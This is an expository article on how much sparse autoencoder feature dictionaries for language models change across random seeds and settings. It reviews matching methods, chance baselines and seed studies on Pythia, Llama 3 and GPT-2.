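# Sensitivity of interpretability findings to random seeds and hyperparameters

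## How feature dictionaries are trained, and how two of them are compared

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Many of their tools must themselves be trained or tuned, so an analyst who repeats the work on the same network with another random seed or hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training or analysis starts) can get a different description of that network. The sensitivity of interpretability findings is how much the description changes when the tool changes but the model does not. Researchers have measured it most often for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a model's internal signals into a long list of parts, many of which people can name.

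### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation, and later layers compute from that vector. In GPT-2 small, an old model that is still popular for experiments because studying it takes little compute, the vector has 768 entries. A single entry often responds to several unrelated things rather than to just one, such as whether the text is in French.

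The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored as a single number, the first minus the second. A value of 1 is read as the first feature alone, −1 as the second alone, and 0 as neither. This is wrong only when both features are on, because they cancel to 0. If each is on one time in a hundred, independently of the other, that happens one time in ten thousand. Superposition therefore works as long as features are rarely on, and that rarity also gives some hope of recovering the individual features.

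An SAE attempts the unpacking. Write $h$ for the activation, with $d$ entries. The encoder turns it into a longer vector $z$ with $F$ entries, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero and leaves none negative. Each entry is a latent. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder vector, which determines when latent $i$ fires. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The decoder vectors form the dictionary, and $F$ is its size. A feature is the property of the input that an analyst takes a latent to represent. Training produces the latents, but saying which feature a latent represents is a further claim about the model.

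Training adjusts the matrices and biases over a great many activations so as to lower a loss, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, R(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents, and $\alpha$ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a sparser code. Two measures describe the trained dictionary. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one token.

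### The hope of a complete list

Some researchers hoped to use feature dictionaries to list every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trace this ambition to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and to Olah, who in 2023 thought this might allow checks of safety properties such as "a model will never lie". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that such a list would have to be unique (there is only one), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no entry is a combination of smaller ones). They call units that meet all three conditions canonical.

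The safety application depends on each property for a different reason. Searching an incomplete list of features cannot establish that nothing in the model represents deceiving the user. A search also cannot settle the question if deception is part of a compound entry with another name. Without uniqueness, two auditors could each search carefully but search different lists. Of these properties, a seed experiment most directly tests uniqueness, but an interpretable latent that appears in one run and not in the next is also evidence against completeness.

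### What the analyst chooses

The first choice is the activation function. The original recipe combines a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, with an L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of $z$. The analyst chooses $\alpha$ and learns the resulting L0 only after training. Because the penalty also falls when latents activate more weakly, this recipe underestimates their magnitudes. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, which fixes sparsity at $k$ from the start. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, below which the latent outputs zero, and is trained with a penalty on L0 itself.

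The analyst must choose the dictionary size, because the number of features is not known in advance. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and Shi and colleagues' survey lists one with 16 million for GPT-4. A broad latent in a small dictionary may be replaced by several narrower ones in a large dictionary (feature splitting). The analyst also picks the sparsity level, the layer, the training text and the number of tokens. SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, covers seven architectures, three sizes and six sparsity levels, which makes 126 combinations without varying the seed, and each dictionary is trained on 500 million tokens.

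Studies differ in what they use the random seed to control. Brzozowski and Chung point out in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) that both the starting weights and the order in which batches of data arrive are random. Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights and gave every run the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed controlled both the starting weights and the sample of text. Two laboratories working independently would differ in both weights and data, so an experiment that varies only the weights, if anything, overstates how well their dictionaries would agree. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that all of them started from the same seed. Agreement between two of those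 dictionaries may be partly due to the shared seed.

### Why two runs can end in different places

The loss used to train an SAE is not convex (bowl-shaped). It has many minima, and training descends from the starting point set by the seed to one nearby. Shuffling a trained SAE's latents, moving each encoder row together with its decoder column, produces a copy with different weights that computes the same function and has the same loss. If the loss were convex, every point on the straight line between two minima would also be a minimum. But halfway between the SAE and its shuffled copy, each latent is an average of two unrelated ones, and a dictionary of such averages reconstructs badly.

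Local optima that differ only in the order of their latents are harmless. Problems arise when optima have different latents but similar loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence they measured to such optima, and acknowledge that one might have expected the optima to share more latents than they did.

A perfect optimiser would fix this only if the problem is identifiable, meaning that the data and the objective single out one solution up to trivial relabelling. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem from the older literature on sparse coding that says when this holds. Suppose every code has at most $k$ active latents, the reconstruction is exact, and no two different codes of that kind produce the same activation (the spark condition). Then two dictionaries fitted to sufficiently varied data must be identical up to order and scale. For a dictionary of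 $F$ latents, the theorem requires the data to include a particular set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ codes. That is 940,800 codes for the toy problem on which Song and colleagues tested the idea, with 16 latents and 3 active, and a 220-digit number for a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 32 active. The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary, since in the toy problem a TopK SAE recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly from 50,000 samples.

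*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ true directions, and that the inputs exercise every combination of $K$ directions richly enough. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must use at least $K$ active latents on some inputs, and at least $2K$ on some inputs if it has fewer than $M$ latents in total. The paper notes that this does not prove such directions exist, and that a sceptic could take so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

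Actual SAEs reconstruct their inputs only approximately, and a fairly good reconstruction guarantees little about whether the learned directions are correct. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained SAEs with the same number of latents on it. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a version of TopK that allots active latents across a whole batch, explained about two thirds of the variance. Yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a learned vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them in the same setting, but an analyst who did not know the true directions would have had to choose between these designs on other grounds.

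### Matching latents that have no order

Latent 17 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 17 in another, so any comparison has to start by pairing latents. The standard measure for this is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

One way to pair the latents is one-to-one. Of all the ways to give each latent in dictionary A its own partner in dictionary B, take the one with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying every possibility, and the score is the average over the chosen pairs:

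$$S_{1:1} = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the possible pairings. Song and colleagues use this score with the sign of the cosine ignored. The other rule, nearest-neighbour matching, lets each latent in A take whichever latent in B is most similar, even if another has taken it already:

$$S_{nn} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\max_{j}\cos(a_i, b_j)$$

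A case with three latents per dictionary shows how the rules can part ways. Let dictionary B consist of the three coordinate axes, $b_1=(1,0,0)$, $b_2=(0,1,0)$ and $b_3=(0,0,1)$, and let dictionary A hold $a_1=(0.8,0.6,0)$, $a_2=(0.8,0,-0.6)$ and $a_3=(0,0,1)$. All six vectors have length 1, so the cosines are just inner products:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
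| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under nearest-neighbour matching, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both paired with $b_1$ at 0.8, and $a_3$ is paired with $b_3$ at 1. The average is 0.87, and with a threshold of 0.7 all three latents of A have a match. One-to-one matching can use $b_1$ only once, so the best possible total is 2.4, from pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ (0.6), $a_2$ with $b_1$ (0.8) and $a_3$ with $b_3$ (1). The average drops to 0.8, and only two of the three pairs clear the threshold. Nearest-neighbour matching also depends on which dictionary one starts from. Starting from B, the best match for $b_2$ is only 0.6, so the share of matched latents is again two thirds.

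The choice between Hungarian and nearest-neighbour matching made little difference in two studies of real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose prefer the Hungarian method on principle, but found that it paired most latents with their nearest neighbours anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest neighbours, which takes less compute. When they compared the results with those of the Hungarian method, the two sets of matched latents overlapped almost completely (their intersection was 0.978 of their union).

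The threshold is more questionable. Most of this literature counts a pair as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Leask and colleagues had an empirical reason for using that figure on GPT-2. When they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, those whose best cosine in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, while closer ones tended to duplicate existing latents and make it worse. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, they used 0.4. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.4 would raise the number of matches under the one-to-one rule from two out of three to three out of three. Papers also differ on which vectors must agree. Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both reach 0.7 and both point to the same partner, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors. Two published percentages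 of "shared features" may therefore measure different things.

Two decoder vectors at the 0.7 cosine threshold are about 46 degrees apart, which is not very close. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) gives a formula for how much two latents differ in what they add to the activations. The squared difference between their contributions, divided by the squared size of the first contribution, is $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$. Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ measures whether the latents fire on the same tokens in the same proportions, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. If two latents fire identically, so that $\rho = r = 1$, a cosine of 0.7 gives a relative squared difference of 0.6. Li's limit for calling two contributions nearly the same is 0.25, which requires a cosine of at least 0.875 for latents that fire identically.

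Latents with matching decoder vectors may fire on entirely different inputs. Li made copies of SAEs that kept the decoder vectors in place but reassigned the encoder vectors to other latents. Every matched pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but removing one latent never changed the model's output in nearly the same way as removing its partner.

### What chance alone would score

A match score means little without knowing what two unrelated dictionaries would score. In three dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.7 with probability 0.15. If the toy dictionary A is compared with three random directions, each latent in A therefore has a 39 per cent chance of having a nearest-neighbour "match" above 0.7.

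High similarity can arise by chance in published tests too. Song and colleagues' synthetic test used 16 latents in 8 dimensions and ignored the sign of the cosine. In that setting, a random direction has a 44 per cent chance of having an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one or more of 16 other random directions. They report a one-to-one score of 0.97 for TopK against the true dictionary, which is far above what chance would produce. Their score of 0.63 for a standard SAE is much harder to interpret without the score of a random dictionary of the same shape for comparison.

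The maximum cosine similarity expected by chance is lower in high dimensions, but it is not zero. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of 32,768 random vectors. The baseline for an average similarity is therefore about 0.15 rather than 0, while practically no latents would exceed 0.7 by chance.

That calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly in space, but those of activations need not be. Brzozowski and Chung grouped the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between two centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 once they subtracted the mean activation. Vectors close to a mean that is far from the origin all point in roughly the same direction, so they look similar by cosine whatever they encode. Latents within one dictionary can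 also point in similar directions. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), pairs of learned latents had high cosines slightly more often than pairs of random vectors.

A better baseline keeps as much of the real procedure as possible and removes only what the dictionary learned in training. As one control, Li trained SAEs with only the decoder vectors frozen at their random starting values. As another, Li shuffled the matches between normally trained SAEs. The test was whether removing a latent changed an image model's output in the same way as removing its match. No matches passed in either control, while 12 to 70 per cent of real matches passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

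Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues' control SAEs, which had frozen or nearly frozen random parts, scored 0.87 on a common automated measure of how well a verbal description predicts when a latent fires. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. A dictionary can therefore look interpretable without having learned much about directions, so good descriptions alone are weak evidence that two runs found the same features.

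### Repeatability, reproducibility and the verdict

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, defines two terms that are useful for this sort of problem. Repeatability is agreement between independent results when one laboratory applies the same method to identical items, with the same operator and equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is agreement between results when different laboratories apply the same method to identical items, with different operators and equipment.

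For SAEs, the identical item is easy to supply because a model's weights can be copied exactly. For its results to be independent, a laboratory testing repeatability has to draw a new seed for each run. Rerunning the code with the same seed should give very nearly the same dictionary, so the laboratory would learn nothing about the method. Reproducibility depends on what counts as "the same method". If the written procedure is only "train a sparse autoencoder", then a laboratory that uses 16,000 latents and another that uses 65,000 have both followed it, and differences in their results due to size count against the method. If the procedure fixes the size, at least one of them has not followed it.

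ISO 5725 deals with methods that give a single number on a continuous scale, but a dictionary is thousands of vectors. One can reduce a pair of dictionaries to a match score and study that score. Alternatively, one can study the verdict that an audit is meant to produce, which is the statement the auditor reports about the model, as distinct from the list of latents behind it. An example of a verdict is "This model represents whether the user is a child, and its answers depend on it."

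Two auditors can agree on a verdict without agreeing on features, and the reverse is also possible. They might share almost no latents and still both report that the model tracks the user's age, because each found some combination of latents that reveals it. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features by what they assert, and they place the claim that information is present in the activations well below the claim that particular directions are the model's own. Only the second claim requires the dictionaries to match. Two auditors with the same dictionary could also disagree, if one accepts a latent's label as proof and the other first wants to see the model's answers change when the latent is removed. A verdict that something is absent is the hardest case, because it depends on all the latents in the dictionary, as well as any that a different seed would have added.

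## Changing only the random seed: Pythia 160M and Llama 3 8B

Paulo and Belrose ran the most direct test of how much an SAE's dictionary depends on its seed. They trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed nothing but the starting weights. Only 42 per cent of the latents in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other. The main figures are the same in their January 2025 preprint and the version they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

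### Two runs on the same activations

Both SAEs were TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on activations from the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M (an MLP is the block in each layer that processes every token separately). They were trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training text. This took about 122,000 updates, with batches of 32 sequences of 2,049 tokens.

Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. The cosines form a high cluster and a low one. They average 0.72 for latents whose two matchings agree on the partner, and 0.33 for the rest. An earlier write-up by EleutherAI, their research group, justifies the 0.7 threshold on the grounds that it excludes more than 99 per cent of the latents whose matchings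 disagree. It must also exclude many latents whose matchings agree, since their average is barely above it. The count is therefore conservative, though still far above chance.

The same write-up reports a shared fraction of 53 per cent rather than 42. Both accounts describe the same layer, dictionary size, number of tokens and matching rule, and neither explains the difference. Eleven percentage points is a large gap for what looks like one experiment, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

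For the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP and found that about 30 per cent were shared. The drop from 42 per cent cannot be attributed to the larger model alone, because the Llama dictionaries also had four times as many latents and were trained on a different dataset. Larger dictionaries lower the overlap on Pythia too.

### What nine runs add

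If each run finds a different part of one long list of features, an auditor could train several SAEs and pool them. Paulo and Belrose tested this by adding seven more seeds on Pythia. They compared all 36 pairs of runs. For every group of two to nine runs, they used each run in turn as the base and counted its latents that had no counterpart in any other run in the group. The share of such latents fell slowly, from 58 per cent with two runs to about 35 per cent with nine.

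If every latent had the same independent 42 per cent chance of having a counterpart in each other run, only about 1 per cent would have none in any of the eight runs ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). The observed share is 35 per cent, so latents differ greatly in how reproducible they are. If the other pairs of runs overlap about as much as the first pair, the latents with at least one counterpart must have one in about five of the eight other runs on average.

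These unmatched latents are a problem for pooling runs. Each run contributes about 11,500 latents that no other run has (35 per cent of 32,768), so nine runs together hold about 103,000 of them, more than three times the size of a single dictionary. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline in unmatched latents significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many seeds one tried. But the curve has only eight points, and the 36 comparisons behind it reuse the same nine runs, so the level at which it flattens is uncertain.

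### Latents without a counterpart

If the unmatched latents are rubbish, an auditor could discard them and keep the rest, but how often a latent fires only partly identifies them. The latents that fire most often have counterparts in all eight other runs, and those that fire least often have none. However, a significant number of unmatched latents fire more often than the average for latents found in every run, so dropping rare latents would leave many irreproducible ones in place.

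Paulo and Belrose also had Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, describe each latent from 40 examples of text. To score a description, they gave the model 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 on which it does not, and asked it to tell them apart using only the description. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, and most of the poorly matched latents had low or middling scores.

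Some unmatched latents scored very well, however. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the second dictionary was only 0.10. The partner's description, a vague one about characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. Another latent, whose description scored 0.91, fires on definite articles and similar words in formal and legal language, while its partner responds to punctuation and short connecting words. For comparison, both latents in a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.75 fire on percentage signs. Paulo and Belrose picked the unmatched examples for having a good description on one side and a poor one on the other, so the examples show that such latents exist but not that they are common.

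If the description is right, an auditor who trained only the second SAE would have no single latent for country names in court citations, though several latents together may still carry that information. Good description scores are also weaker evidence than they look. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that partly random dictionaries earned almost the same description scores as trained ones and did as well on an editing test (0.73 against 0.72). *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) reports that on two models, one of them Pythia 160M, description scores depend on how the analyst sets up the scoring as well as on the latents.

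### What raises and lowers the overlap

Paulo and Belrose then varied the SAEs' settings and measured the overlap between seeds. Overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active on each token, and it rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. SAEs trained on MLP outputs had more overlap than those trained on the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to) in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

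EleutherAI also tried a looser rule, counting a latent as shared whenever matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, however low the cosine similarity. In larger dictionaries, with 131,000 latents, more than 30 per cent still failed this test. Each such comparison took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory. The time grows with the cube of the number of latents, which is one reason Hungarian comparisons of dictionaries with millions of latents are unlikely soon.

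One proposed cause of these differences between seeds is feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on cases that a more specific latent already handles. For example, a latent for words beginning with L may fail to fire on "lion" because another latent handles that word. If different cases were absorbed under different seeds, the general latents would differ between runs. In its write-up, EleutherAI favours this explanation for the unmatched latents that fire often. Paulo and Belrose later argue that absorption cannot be the main cause. Absorption increases with training, so if it were the main cause, longer training should have reduced the overlap between seeds, but the overlap increased. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they caution that researchers have mostly used the test for it on the residual stream and that it may miss absorption in MLPs. The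 effect of dictionary size does fit the absorption explanation, since larger dictionaries have more absorption and less overlap.

Overlap between seeds also depends on the activation function. Paulo and Belrose report that on GPT-2, SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, also shared more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this is because TopK is discontinuous. A tiny change in an activation can push one latent out of the top $k$ and let another in, which may make an already non-convex problem worse. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes small changes to the architecture and training of TopK SAEs that improve stability between runs.

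### Earlier reports of agreement above 90 per cent

According to Paulo and Belrose, two earlier studies of GPT-2, one by Leask and colleagues and the other *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found more than 90 per cent of latents shared between seeds. They give two reasons why their own figures are lower: the earlier dictionaries were smaller, and they used ReLU rather than TopK.

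Dictionary size does not convincingly explain why the end-to-end study found more agreement. Its dictionaries began with 46,080 latents, and the ordinary SAE in its main comparison had about 26,000 that still fired at the end of training. Paulo and Belrose used 36 latents per activation dimension for GPT-2, or about 27,600. The earlier study's SAEs also trained on only about 410 million tokens, and their seed changed the sample of text as well as the starting weights, both of which should have made agreement harder. The remaining explanations are the activation function and the measure. The end-to-end study measured each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other dictionary, and did not require the encoder and decoder to match the same latent. But Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one matching and nearest neighbours give nearly the same shared fraction, so the measure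 probably explains less of the difference than the activation function does.

Even SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty can learn different features from different seeds, depending on what they are trained to reproduce. The end-to-end study included SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of reconstructing its activations. These had the same activation function and penalty as the ordinary SAEs, but learned quite different features from one seed to the next. When the researchers added a term for reconstructing the activations of later layers, the features were again consistent across seeds. Apparently, many different dictionaries can produce the right output, but far fewer can also reproduce the later activations that lead to it.

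A second positive result has a different problem, which is that the SAEs it compared share a starting seed. In 2024 Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between Gemma Scope SAEs on adjacent layers of Gemma 2, which seemed to show that a feature can be followed from layer to layer. Because all Gemma Scope SAEs start from the same seed, latent 17, for example, may start out pointing in the same direction at both layers. If training turns it only part of the way, the two versions will resemble each other at the end even if the model has nothing in common at those layers. Paulo and Belrose call the positive result "likely dependent" on the shared seed. They did not measure the effect, which would require training SAEs on adjacent layers from different seeds and matching them again.

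### Were the runs simply too short?

Overlap rises with training time, so the two runs with 42 per cent overlap might converge on the same dictionary if trained for longer. Several studies from 2026 undermine the natural objection that researchers stop training once reconstruction stops improving.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tracked reconstruction error and decoder similarity while training TopK SAEs with different seeds on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error had levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). At that point, when training would usually stop, the dictionaries were no more alike than random ones. Their decoder vectors kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs, until their average best cosine settled at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the score of random dictionaries (about 0.30).

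The pattern also appeared in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. On the largest, Liu varied the dictionary size between 1.3 and 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use. Seeds at first seemed to stop agreeing beyond a certain size, but with enough training that limit disappeared, and all sizes reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score. Paulo and Belrose may therefore have seen less agreement with larger dictionaries partly because they trained them too briefly, although their dictionaries were much larger relative to the model's activations than Liu's. Liu's multiples still amount to an average cosine of only about 0.5, because random dictionaries of this size score about 0.1 in 1,024 dimensions.

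High agreement early in training can also be misleading. When Liu used resampling, which gives new weights to latents that never fire, the similarity between seeds rose sharply to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of runs without resampling. Liu regards the peak as a by-product of training rather than a sign that both runs had found the same structure.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (also titled *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*) reaches a similar conclusion with more controls, comparing every similarity score with that of random dictionaries. In short runs on a stored set of activations, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of the decoder vectors was still within 1.5 per cent of the random score. Longer training made the decoder vectors more similar, but agreement in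 when the latents fire and what they do lagged behind. Even when a long run produces well-matched decoders, some matched pairs of latents may therefore behave differently.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the seed. They trained SAEs on between 5 and 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. At 25 million tokens the reconstruction was already close to the reference. By Paulo and Belrose's definition, the share of matched latents was still low and rising:

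| Training tokens | ReLU, shared with reference | BatchTopK, shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

These percentages are probably higher than different seeds would have given, for the same reason as in the Gemma Scope case. The runs very likely shared a seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). If the starting weights were unrelated, the chance of the numbers matching would be at most 1 in 16,384 per pair.

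Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it become identical, up to order, as the data grows without limit. Two of the conditions for this are that the objective has only one best dictionary and that training finds it. The seed experiments cast doubt on both conditions. More data removes differences due to sampling, but if two dictionaries are equally good, training can still arrive at either one.

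For the Pythia result, Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens as Ghosh and colleagues did in their longest run, well past the stage at which SAEs from two seeds look no more similar than random ones. Paulo and Belrose's results on training time suggest that SAEs trained even longer would share more than 42 per cent. The available evidence does not suggest that they would share everything, since the similarity between Liu's SAEs levelled off well below a cosine of 1.

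## Ninety-six training runs on GPT-2: which features come back

In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, some latents reappeared under a new seed much more reliably than others, but nine runs are too few to estimate how often any particular latent reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which is enough to estimate this for each latent.

### The chance that a latent comes back

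All 96 runs trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, 64 active on each token, on the residual stream at layer 7. Each run used the same billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, in the same order. Only the starting weights differed, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment.

The method takes one run as the anchor. For each latent in it, Gerasimov and colleagues count how many of the other 95 dictionaries contain a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The resulting share estimates the latent's reappearance probability:

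$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{m=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(m)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ in the anchor, $e_j^{(m)}$ is that of latent $j$ in run $m$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of $\hat{p}_i$ is at most about 0.05. If a latent never reappears, its true probability of reappearing is below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in at most four).

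The average latent came back in about 75 per cent of the runs, but the distribution has a peak at each end. Of the latents, 52.2 per cent were stable and 9.8 per cent were unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues report that relatively few lay near the middle, but 38 per cent of the dictionary was neither stable nor unstable. These latents must have come back in roughly 60 per cent of runs on average to give the overall mean of 75 per cent, so an auditor who finds one of them in one run cannot count on finding it in the next.

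The exact shares are uncertain. In a comparison of layers, the same paper gives 8.0 per cent unstable and 44.7 per cent stable for what looks like the same setting, and does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the comparison used fewer runs (a related chart uses 21 per layer). Fewer runs would make the estimates noisier, so more of the latents just above the 95 per cent line would fall below it.

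### Other kinds of SAE, and longer training

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for other SAE designs at the same layer and dictionary size. These are the results at roughly equal sparsity:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
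| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels. TopK and BatchTopK are almost indistinguishable, so the hard limit on active latents seems to matter more than whether it applies per token or per batch.

In the table, the designs that reconstruct better have fewer stable latents, partly because the rows differ in explained variance. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 reconstruct about equally well (explained variance of 0.856 and 0.862), but only 0.6 per cent of the ReLU SAE's latents are unstable, against 5.3 per cent for TopK. The ReLU SAE needs almost three times as many active latents, however. JumpReLU and TopK both reached an explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU with 93 active latents and 3.8 per cent unstable, and TopK with 80 active latents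 and 11.8 per cent unstable. Good reconstruction therefore does not require as much seed dependence as TopK has.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training of the main TopK SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of latents fell early on, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Training on ten times as many tokens as in the main runs lowered it by less than two percentage points. The stable share kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Stopping too early may explain why some latents in the middle group are missing from some runs, but it does not explain most of the unstable ones.

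The unstable share also depends on the model and layer. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, it ranged from 0.5 per cent at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B to 21.9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2. In both models it was lower in later layers.

### Why 75 per cent here and 42 per cent before

The mean of 0.75 is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent on Pythia and 30 per cent on Llama, since all three estimate the chance that a latent has a match in one other dictionary. The 52.2 per cent that are stable met a much stricter criterion.

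GPT-2 and the smaller dictionary cannot explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, the size Paulo and Belrose used, on a version of Pythia 160M. At layer 7, 56.9 per cent of latents were stable, meaning that each had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. Counting only these, two runs share at least 54 per cent of their latents on average.

One remaining difference is that Paulo and Belrose's matching rule also covers the encoder vectors. The studies also used different training text, and one examined the residual stream while the other examined MLP outputs. Neither study separates these causes, but the stricter matching rule probably explains much of the difference in results. The Llama result differs in all these ways and also comes from a larger model and a dictionary with 131,000 latents.

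The word "stable" can mean different things in different studies. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report that 57 per cent of latents at layer 6 of GPT-2 were stable under the same decoder rule. They trained only three seeds, so a latent counted as stable if it had a match in both other runs. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.75 would pass that test 56 per cent of the time but almost never pass one with 95 comparisons.

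### What the unstable latents do

In the main GPT-2 runs, unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. Given the sizes of the two groups, about 3 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable and about 38 are stable.

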